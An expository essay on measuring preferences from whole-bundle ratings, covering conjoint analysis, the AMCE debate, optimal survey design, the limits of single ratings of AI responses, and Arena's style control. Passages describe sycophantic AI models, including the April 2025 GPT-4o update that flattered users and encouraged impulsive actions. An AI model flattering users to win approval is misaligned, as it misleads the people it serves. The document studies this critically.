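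With yes-or-no answers, even the average is harder to recover. Suppose half the people value a bundle at 4 and half at −2, for an average of 1. On the logistic curve, the two groups accept it 98% and 12% of the time, or 55% overall. But a 55% acceptance rate corresponds to a value of only 0.2 on that curve. The estimate is off because the curve flattens near the top and bottom, where stronger feelings hardly change people's answers.

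*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes to correct this by recording how long people take to choose. Its model assumes that people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. The method uses each choice and its timing to estimate how strongly the person preferred one option, then relates these estimates to the differences between the options. With enough data, it recovers the population's average values even when people differ widely, if the model of decision times is correct and people's values are unrelated to the pairs they see.

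### Conjoint analysis

*Conjoint analysis* is a survey method for measuring how much each feature of a bundle matters. Marketing researchers introduced it in the early 1970s to study what consumers want from a product, and political scientists now use it widely. Respondents rate or choose between *profiles*, which are descriptions of, say, political candidates. Each profile is a bundle with one value for each of several attributes, such as age or profession.

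In 2012, Hainmueller and colleagues asked 311 Americans to judge up to six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates each. The candidates varied in eight attributes. Religion, education, profession, income, ethnic background and age each had six possible values, while gender and military service had two. That made 186,624 possible candidates, but respondents rated only 3,466 profiles, so the experiment could not measure the popularity of every one.

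The researchers instead drew each attribute at random, independently of the others, so candidates with military service had, on average, the same mix of ages, religions and incomes as candidates without it. Apart from chance, any difference in how often respondents chose the two groups had to come from military service itself.

The quantity that such an experiment estimates is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). To define the effect of being rich, imagine a rich candidate facing a particular opponent, and find the probability that a respondent chooses the rich candidate. Make the candidate poor, keep everything else the same, and find the probability again. The difference is the effect of wealth in that one contest. The AMCE is the average of this difference over all combinations of the candidate's other attributes and the opponent's attributes, and over all respondents:

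AMCE = average of [P(chosen | rich, everything else) − P(chosen | poor, everything else)]

Nobody can observe the same contest once with a candidate rich and once with that candidate poor. But if attributes are randomised independently, the difference between the rates at which respondents choose rich and poor candidates is an unbiased estimate of wealth's average marginal component effect (AMCE). If respondents choose 520 of 1,000 rich candidates and 480 of 1,000 poor ones, the estimated AMCE is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, or four percentage points.

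In the real experiment, being a Mormon instead of having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of winning a respondent's support by 14 percentage points. Respondents also rated each candidate on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. An Ivy League education raised this rating by 0.13 compared with having no degree. An income of $5.1 million lowered the rating by 0.03 compared with an income of $32,000, but had almost no effect on the choices. Ratings can therefore be used to detect a mild dislike that doesn't show in choices, though this drop was only about twice its standard error.

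For the estimate to hold, respondents must judge a pair the same way whatever other pairs they see, and the order of the two profiles must not matter. The researchers must also assign the attributes at random and give every combination they want to study some chance of appearing. They can partly test the assumptions about respondents. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues compared the results from each respondent's five choices. The penalty for an immigrant who needed an interpreter ranged from 13 to 19 points, and the differences between rounds were small enough to be due to chance.

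The method does not require people to add up the values of the attributes or follow any other rule. If attributes interact, the AMCE averages over the interactions, which a researcher can also examine separately. In the immigration experiment, being a doctor instead of a janitor raised an immigrant's probability of admission by 22 percentage points if the immigrant had no plans to look for work. For immigrants who already had a contract with an employer, the gain was only 7 points and could have been due to chance.

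Because it is an average, the AMCE depends on which profiles people see. In the example with the bonus, item A adds 2 to a bundle without B and 3 to a bundle with B. If half of the bundles contain B, the average effect of A is 2.5, and if nine in ten contain it, the average is 2.9. The three-bundle calculation also gave 2.5 for A, which is a correct average effect but not the value of A on its own. Randomisation would also correct the value of C, giving an average effect of −1.

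De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai have therefore drawn attention to the distribution of profiles in conjoint experiments. Hainmueller and colleagues recommended making every combination equally likely unless there was a strong reason not to, but in his slides *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020), Imai advises never using equal probabilities without a justification. His advice seems safer where interactions are likely, since real candidates' attributes are not evenly mixed.

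The AMCE is still one of the quantities that conjoint studies most often estimate, according to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026). In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 respondents judged a total of 256,302 profiles, each describing a proposal for regulating AI. Each person saw only 18 profiles, in nine pairs, so the study looked for differences of opinion by comparing groups of respondents. Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto (2021), in *Item Response Theory for Conjoint Survey Experiments*, warn that the standard approach has important limitations for studying how respondents differ.

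### The dispute over what the average means

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) object that the AMCE can be positive for a feature that most people dislike, because it mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Imai reproduces their example, in which five voters rank four candidates. In the table below, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked lower, as in the Borda count.

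| Points | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 1 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 0 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer a man to a woman of the same party, and voters 4 and 5 prefer a woman, so the majority for men is three to two. But voters 1, 2 and 3 care more about party than gender, so each gives the two men 4 points in total and the two women 2. Voters 4 and 5 care more about gender, so each gives the women 5 points and the men 1. The women get 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16 points and the men get 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14.

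Each point is also one vote in a contest between two candidates. Each of the two women could win five votes against each of three opponents, or 30 in total, and they win 16. The men win 14 of a possible 30. The AMCE of being a woman is therefore 16/30 − 14/30 = 1/15, or about seven percentage points, even though most voters prefer men.

The calculation works because of a general link between the AMCE and the Borda count. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik prove that when all profiles are equally likely, a feature's AMCE is proportional to the difference in average Borda score between profiles with the feature and profiles without it. Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, who defend the AMCE, accept this result and extend it to profiles that are not equally likely. They weight each possible opponent by how often it appears, and the result holds as long as the researcher draws the two profiles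 in a pair independently.

The AMCE's defenders reply that it was meant to measure a feature's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, and that it does so whatever form voters' preferences take, as long as the respondents and profiles resemble the voters and candidates in the election. In the example, women win 53% of their possible votes and men win 47%. They also think that how strongly voters hold a preference should matter, since real candidates differ in many ways at once. Most people might prefer a candidate who is right-handed like themselves if everything else were equal, but hardly anyone would decide their vote on that basis. Counting how many people prefer each option would make handedness look important, while its AMCE would be close to zero.

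"Intensity" here means only how much a voter cares about one attribute compared with another. Gender matters a lot to voters 4 and 5 compared with party, but the rankings cannot show whether they feel strongly about the election. A bored voter who chooses entirely by gender has as much influence on the AMCE as a passionate one who does the same.

A larger share of the vote does not guarantee more victories, either. In the example, the men win three of their four contests against women. Imai notes that researchers need a model of people's preferences to estimate either a candidate's chance of winning or the fraction of voters who prefer a feature. Abramson and his co-authors have worked on estimating that fraction with machine learning.

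Imai concludes that the two sides agree about the mathematics and disagree only about which quantity is useful for studying elections. That disagreement disappears if the attributes don't interact with each other or with the kind of person answering. In the example, the AMCE and the issue-wise majority disagree because voters differ from one another. Every voter could be adding up fixed values for party and gender, with voters 1, 2 and 3 giving 2 to a Republican and 1 to a man, and voters 4 and 5 giving 2 to a woman and 1 to a Democrat. Separable preferences are therefore not enough to make the AMCE agree with the issue-wise majority.

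The defenders are right about vote shares, but the sign of an AMCE is not a reliable guide to whether most people want an item. It would be better to ask people directly, or to show them pairs of bundles that differ only in that item. If every contest in the example were between a man and a woman of the same party, the men would win three to two each time.

### Choosing which bundles to show

Researchers can learn much more from the same number of answers if they choose the bundles well. Suppose that a person's scores are additive but contain random errors, which are independent and have the same variance, σ², for every bundle. With the bundles {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, the estimate of A is

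A = ({A, B} + {A, C} − {B, C}) / 2

The variance of this estimate is 3σ²/4, and the same is true for B and C. If the person scored each item alone, the variance would be σ². Scoring the three bundles gives more precise estimates because each bundle provides information about two items. This advantage could vanish if people find bundles harder to score and make larger errors.

Poorly chosen bundles can be much worse than asking about the items one by one. The bundles {A, B, C}, {A, B} and {A, C} give a variance of 2σ² for B and C and 3σ² for A. Estimating A as precisely as with the three pairs would take four times as many answers.

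*Optimal design* is the theory of making this choice. One common approach, *D-optimal design*, treats the uncertainty about all the values as a region with one dimension for each unknown, and picks the questions that make the region's volume as small as possible. Asking about the three pairs gives half the volume that asking about three single items does.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to questions in which a person scores or ranks a list of several options. If *d* numerical features describe each option and its value is a weighted sum of them, some optimal design needs at most *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different lists, or 55 for ten features, however many are available. Researchers can calculate which lists it is best to use, and how often to use each, before anyone answers a question.

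Showing all the lists equally often can be far less efficient than the optimal design. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a case with three features in which only one list contains any information about one of them. If 1,000 lists are shown at random, that list appears about once in every 1,000 questions. The theoretical limit on the error is then roughly proportional to *dL*/*n*, where *L* is the number of lists and *n* the number of questions, compared with *d*²/*n* for the optimal design. In experiments on question-answering data, the optimal design also produced fewer ranking mistakes than the alternatives tested.

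These gains depend on having the right model. The three pairs are efficient for estimating additive scores, but they leave no information for detecting a bonus when A and B appear together. A researcher who suspects interactions must include them as features, and ten items with all their pairs make 55 features. When Hainmueller and colleagues proposed full randomisation, the usual advice in conjoint analysis was to use a small, carefully selected set of profiles. Randomisation may need more answers, but researchers do not need to know in advance which interactions they can ignore.

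### When recovery works

To recover how people value single items, a researcher must know which items each bundle contained. That is easy in a survey, where the researcher wrote the bundles. The items must also have varied separately, which is less likely when the bundles weren't designed for research. If legislators always put the same two clauses in the same bills, no amount of voting data will separate opinions on them.

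The model must then include the interactions that matter. Imai suggests that with samples of typical size, researchers can ignore interactions among three or more attributes, which still leaves every pairwise interaction to consider. A useful check is to hold out some bundles and see whether the estimated values predict their scores. A model can pass this test and still be wrong about a combination that appears in none of the bundles.

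People's answers must also be reasonably consistent, and in conjoint surveys they often aren't. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (King, 2024) draws on at least 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents and finds a large amount of error, which biases the results if researchers ignore it. Suppose respondents pick the profile they like less 20% of the time, whatever the pair. A true effect of 10 percentage points would then look like 6, because the 20% of answers that are wrong would cancel out another 20% that are right. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not remove this bias. But if respondents made these errors independently, they would give the same answer to a repeated question only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a researcher could estimate the error rate by repeating a question and then correct for it. King says adding one question to a survey is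 enough.

Even when all these conditions are met, a researcher who collects only a few answers from each of many people may learn only their average opinions. To learn one person's opinions on ten items, the researcher needs at least ten scores from that person, even if the scores are additive and free of error. Asking about the ten items directly may then be simpler, unless they make no sense on their own.

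## What does one rating of a multi-part response fail to record?

A comparison between two responses carries at most one *bit* of information, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Ten good-or-bad judgments on the parts of a response could carry up to ten bits. If a developer already expects raters to pick response A 73% of the time, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the comparison carries only about 0.84 bits. The ten judgments also carry less than ten bits if they tend to agree, for instance because a rater who likes a response marks every part of it as good.

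Collecting more detailed feedback need not take much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four raters compared pairs of long responses and highlighted passages they liked or disliked. They marked about five passages per response and ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each. Comparing and highlighting took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than comparing alone, probably because the raters had to read both responses closely in either case. They agreed moderately on which response was better but almost never marked exactly the same passages for the same reasons. They weren't asked to mark every fault, so they may have agreed more than their marks suggest.

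A single comparison does not record which part decided the verdict, how the rater weighed the parts against each other, how strong the preference was, or which parts the rater never checked.

### Which part decided the verdict

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Answer A gives the correct deadline for a claim and includes a polite draft letter. Answer B gives the wrong deadline and has no letter. A rater picks A, perhaps because of the deadline or the letter.

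The rater's reason for choosing A matters when the policy writes a third answer with an excellent letter and the wrong deadline. That answer should score low if the rater chose A for its deadline, but high if the rater chose A for its letter. This is the aliasing problem described earlier, and only comparisons that vary the deadline and the letter separately can solve it.

### How the rater weighed the parts

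Even a developer who knows what the rater thinks of every part may not know how the rater weighed the parts against each other. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria met by the first answer have weights of 0.35 each and the other two have weights of 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

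A rater who picks the first answer reveals only that they give the number of options and the cost together more than half the weight. They might care almost entirely about cost, or value all four criteria nearly equally.

Many comparisons contain no such conflict. Pan and colleagues analysed HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judge pairs of AI systems on four criteria and also name an overall winner. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, at least one criterion favoured one side and none favoured the other. The remaining cases include some in which three criteria favoured one side and only "trust, ethics and safety" favoured the other. The paper's counts imply that people who named an overall winner in these cases chose the side they had rated worse on safety 211 times out of 225, or 94%. When the only criterion favouring the other side was not safety, they chose the side rated worse on that criterion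 97% of the time. Safety therefore seems to have mattered slightly more than the other criteria, but it seldom outweighed all three. A developer with only the overall verdicts would see 211 wins and no sign that the winners had been rated worse on safety.

MultiPref, another public dataset, has 10,461 comparisons. Four raters judged each one overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues selected 2,707 overall verdicts where, ignoring ties, the rater's own judgments on the three qualities all favored one response, and the other three raters' average judgments also all favored one response, though not always the same one. The overall verdict contradicted the rater's own judgments in only 0.6% of these cases, but the other raters' averages in 28.8%. A developer therefore cannot safely use other people's judgments of the separate qualities to explain one person's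 overall verdict.

The figure of 0.6% may make raters look more systematic than they are. Raters would produce this result whether they added up the parts to reach a verdict or formed an overall impression and then marked the parts to match, which psychologists call a *halo effect*.

AI judges can also leave their trade-offs unstated. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol pairs of responses with conflicting strengths, without saying how to weigh the criteria. They showed each of the 200 pairs in both orders, and the model picked a winner in 44% of the 400 trials. In about two-thirds of those decisions, it gave no premise that would justify the trade-off.

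### How strong the preference was

Recording only which of two answers a rater preferred leaves out how much the difference between them matters. Suppose a rater compares two answers about cleaning a bathroom that are identical except for a typo in one. In the next pair, one answer warns against mixing bleach with ammonia and the other recommends it. A developer who stores only the winner of each pair cannot tell that the second preference is far more important.

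Strength of preference matters when a developer has to choose between policies that sometimes fail. Suppose one policy gives a good answer 95% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time, while another always gives a mediocre answer. Raters prefer good to mediocre and mediocre to dangerous. If good, mediocre and dangerous answers are worth 1, 0 and −5, the first policy averages 0.7 and is the better choice. If a dangerous answer is worth −50 instead, the first policy averages −1.55 and is much worse. Raters would make the same choices between answers in both cases.

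Repeated comparisons would reveal the strength of a preference, as repeated answers about bundles do. But *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that in large-scale RLHF, raters typically see each comparison only once. The reward model's estimate of strength then depends on how it generalises between different comparisons.

*ResponseRank* is a training method that uses other signs of preference strength to rank comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest. It trains the reward model to give wider score gaps to comparisons higher in the ranking. When a sign means different things for different people, the method ranks comparisons only against others from the same rater, since a fast reader who hesitates may take as long as a slow reader who is certain. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signs of strength on MultiPref and tested the resulting reward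 models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Sign of strength | Result compared with standard Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 percentage points better |
| The rater's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points better, which could be due to chance |
| Time taken | Performed poorly |

When it used agreement as the sign of strength, the method matched standard training on the benchmark with about 30% fewer comparisons. The raters' own labels may have helped less because "slight" was more common than "clear", so the method could not pair a third of the comparisons with one of a different strength. The recorded times also included judging each quality and writing justifications, which may explain why they were less useful here than response times are in the decision-making models described earlier.

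Agreement among raters differs from the strength of one person's preference. Kaufmann and colleagues count a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtract preferences for the other response, and divide by four, the number of raters. Four slight preferences for the same response score 0.5, the same as two clear preferences and two ties. This agreement score may also have helped by revealing unreliable choices. The standard method trained on one randomly chosen rater's verdict for each comparison, while the agreement score used all four raters' verdicts and so could show when the others rejected the chosen one.

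Developers can also lose information about how strong preferences are when they pool ratings. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people rated the strength of their preference in each comparison. The developers kept the three ratings closest to each other, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. If one rater slightly prefers A, another slightly prefers B and a third sees no difference, the result is zero, the same as if all three saw no difference.

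### What the rater never checked

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a long contract. Summary A is clearer but misstates a clause on page 31. Summary B is accurate but dull. The rater picks A without opening the contract. Another rater reads page 31, notices the mistake, decides it is minor and also picks A. The developer receives the same data from both and can't tell that only the second rater noticed the error.

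The two cases call for different remedies. The first rater needs more time or a tool that finds the relevant clause. The second rater is already well informed, so a developer who wants accuracy to count for more must change the instructions or the weight that training gives to accuracy.

Casual users probably leave more unchecked than paid raters do. The French government runs a website where people compare AI responses in French, and its developers warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both responses carefully before voting. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs raters' preferences with estimates of where they looked and in what order. One rater, comparing ideas for flavouring beef patties, lingered over the preferred response's claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". Such data can show that someone skipped a paragraph, but a person can look at a false claim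 for a long time without checking it.

Asking several raters helps if at least one of them finds a mistake. *HelpSteer3-Preference* discards a comparison if even the three closest ratings are far apart, partly because such disagreement suggests that someone missed something important. An error that every rater misses causes no disagreement, so it passes this filter.

### What overall verdicts reward

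Several studies suggest that some of raters' mistakes and private trade-offs don't cancel out across many comparisons, which makes the missing information more harmful.

In an early test, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, for ten types of error. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

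Raters may not have noticed some of these errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, without telling the crowdworkers, and checked some of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), though good answers may legitimately sound more assertive.

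Even when crowdworkers rated qualities separately, their judgment of one seemed to affect their rating of another. The researchers sometimes replaced a response with one written for a different prompt, which should have been irrelevant but no less factual. Crowdworkers marked the replacements down for factual errors as well, as a halo effect would predict.

The models in these experiments are now old, but newer work has found a similar problem among experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B was second from last in preference but failed in 6.8%. The models weren't all tested on the same cases, so these figures can't establish which is safer.

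Comparing answers to the same prompt is more informative. Elhassan and colleagues found that "surface" features explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than differences in harmlessness and accuracy did. But these features included clarity and completeness as well as length, and completeness is hardly superficial in medicine, where an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous. The result shows that clinicians often choose for reasons other than safety, some of which may be good.

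The effect of length alone can be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Raters may also prefer a longer answer because it contains more information, so *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) measures length separately from the share of a response's content that is missing from the other response. There is less evidence on formatting. The French developers list emojis and a conversational style among the features that may attract votes, but they present this as a possible bias, not a measured effect.

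There is stronger evidence that people reward models that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports one experiment with hypothetical conversations and another with live ones. In both, participants rated the quality of a *sycophantic* model, which tended to agree with and validate them, 9% higher than that of a less agreeable model. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

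In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who saw only their choices could easily confuse satisfaction at being understood with satisfaction with the advice.

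### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy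 in check".

A new signal can do this even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the ratings have 10% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 30%, it trails by 0.2 points, so training favours the flattering answer.

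OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and its two posts do not establish how much of the problem the thumbs data caused. In the second post, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each of the changes "may have played a part". It describes no experiment in which it removed only the new signal. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The first post mentions thumbs ratings as part of how the company normally trains its models, so only the additional reward signal was new, not the use of such ratings.

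Users' overall verdicts also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The company gave the new version to a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, choices between responses and amount of use all looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' unease.

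Asking users to rate each part separately might not have prevented this. Someone who enjoys being told that a bad plan is brilliant might rate both the tone and the advice highly. With separate ratings, OpenAI could at least have checked whether approval was rising because of accuracy or warmth.

### The case for judging the whole

The testers' vague sense that something was off was an overall judgment, and it turned out to be right. A rating of a whole response can reflect qualities that a list of its parts would leave out. An answer about salaries might advise someone to ask for a raise now and, two paragraphs later, to wait until the annual review. That answer is incoherent even if each piece of advice would be sound on its own. A summary of a political dispute can be unbalanced even if every sentence is true, because all the facts it includes help one side. And a thorough, accurate explanation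 can be useless to the ten-year-old who asked for it if the child can't follow it.

A developer could add "coherence" or "balance" to the list of criteria, but raters would still have to consider the whole response to judge either one. Experts also recognise some qualities that they find hard to specify in advance, such as whether a legal argument is persuasive.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether overall judgments have an advantage in practice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce documents for 30 realistic legal tasks, using different prompts to create three levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored documents against detailed rubrics and compared pairs of documents as wholes, with about 50 judgments of each kind per task. The researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no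 relationship, the comparisons averaged 0.908 and the rubrics 0.150. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, with success rates of 67% for comparisons and 54% for rubrics, where guessing would give 50%. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

These results seriously challenge the idea that splitting a judgment into parts always improves it, but they depend on how the researchers created the differences in quality. If the prompts mainly changed style and depth, a rubric that awards points for specific legal content could miss those differences and still catch a false citation that an overall comparison would overlook. Lawyers could also score highly at recovering the intended order without checking every claim.

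The experiment also changed two things at once. Lawyers using the rubrics scored one document at a time, while those making comparisons saw two. Yang and colleagues cite a long-standing observation that people are better at telling two things apart than at giving each an absolute score. Some of the advantage may therefore come from comparing documents rather than from judging each one as a whole. Having lawyers compare two documents on each criterion would separate the two explanations.

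## Can existing ratings of whole responses be taken apart afterwards?

Developers and researchers already have large collections of whole-response ratings. With enough comparisons, they can estimate how much each feature of a response tends to matter to raters, much as conjoint analysis estimates the effect of a candidate's profession. But conjoint researchers assign features at random, while the features of AI responses appear in whatever combinations the models produce.

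The usual method describes each response as a *vector*, a list with one number for each feature. In the example of the tenant's deposit, one number could be 1 if the answer gives the right deadline and 0 if not, and another could do the same for the draft letter. A *logistic regression* then looks for the weights that make the raters' choices most likely:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

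Here d₁ is the amount of the first feature in A minus the amount in B, and w₁ is that feature's weight, or coefficient. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features as each response's score. If the right deadline has a weight of 1.2 and the letter has a weight of 0.7, an answer with both beats an answer with neither 87% of the time. An answer with only the right deadline beats one with only the letter 62% of the time.

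A coefficient describes how the odds of winning change when a response gains one unit of a feature and the other features in the regression stay the same. A coefficient of 1.2 multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. This raises a 50% chance of winning to 77% but a 90% chance only to 97%, so researchers often report the average change in win rate instead.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one strength for each AI model. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) adds four features to this calculation: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

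For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) count as nearly equal in length, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. After rescaling, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the other three features had one above 0.031. One extra unit of length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

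The correction lowers the strength of models that tend to write long answers. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, and its answers are typically one unit longer. The 60% corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, so the estimate is that A would win only 54% of the time if the answers were equally long. Corrections of this kind moved some models a long way in August 2024:

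| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The right-hand column is not a ranking by substance alone. The regression includes each model's strength, so the length coefficient comes from cases where a model's answer was longer or shorter than usual relative to its opponent's. If a model writes more when it knows more about the subject, the coefficient includes some of the effect of that knowledge. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning that makes an answer both longer and better, and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

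In 2025 Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which an AI model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. The value of a tone depends on the request, and a single coefficient for each tone can't capture that.

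Arena still publishes a style-controlled ranking. Its staff updated the data by hand after a user, andreferretti, noticed in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash, which joined the leaderboard in May 2026, was missing. The company now applies the same technique to biases unrelated to style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a feature for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time. Since June, Arena has run a separate ranking of AI agents that uses behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent produces, as well as votes.

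### Finding the features automatically

Style control can measure only the features somebody thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding features in the data.

They first convert each response into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from only a few active features. It has 32 features and uses about four for each pair. A positive value means the first response has more of that feature, and a negative value means the second does.

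The features are numbers without descriptions, so the researchers show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies the resulting description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values. They then use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects raters' choices, controlling for length.

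The first two stages don't use the raters' choices. They show what a dataset could measure, since raters can't express a preference about something that never differs between the responses. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose raters had the same instructions to start conversations about their values. In PRISM, which took its responses from 21 models, the responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model had to write four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

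The researchers analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding. The table shows how some features changed a response's predicted chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
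| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

On average, the short list of features improved on guessing about two-thirds as much as a conventional reward model did when predicting choices. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices. An AI judge found that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair of responses, compared with 33% when features were picked at random from the inactive ones.

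Many of the refusals that lost on LMArena had correctly declined a harmful request, while the winning response had complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the verdict in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss elsewhere. The researchers used their method to find the comparisons, but overruling the raters was their own judgment.

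### Writing principles and testing them

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for explanations in plain language from the start. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and an AI model uses them to judge responses. The inverse problem is to find a short list of principles that would lead an AI judge to the verdicts that raters have already given. Their algorithm has five steps:

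1. A language model sees each pair and the verdict, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The algorithm picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle separately to the comparisons. It records which response the principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant.
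5. The algorithm discards principles that are wrong more often than right, or relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect verdicts and keeps the top few.

The final list of principles is hard to test because a language model's judgments often match the raters' even without it. On ordinary data from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, the principles did not improve GPT-4o's predictions. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the verdicts. GPT-4o alone agreed with only 27% of the reversed verdicts, but with principles derived from 65 comparisons it agreed with 66% of the verdicts on 65 new ones. The algorithm had therefore extracted some information about the verdicts, though a third of the predictions were still wrong.

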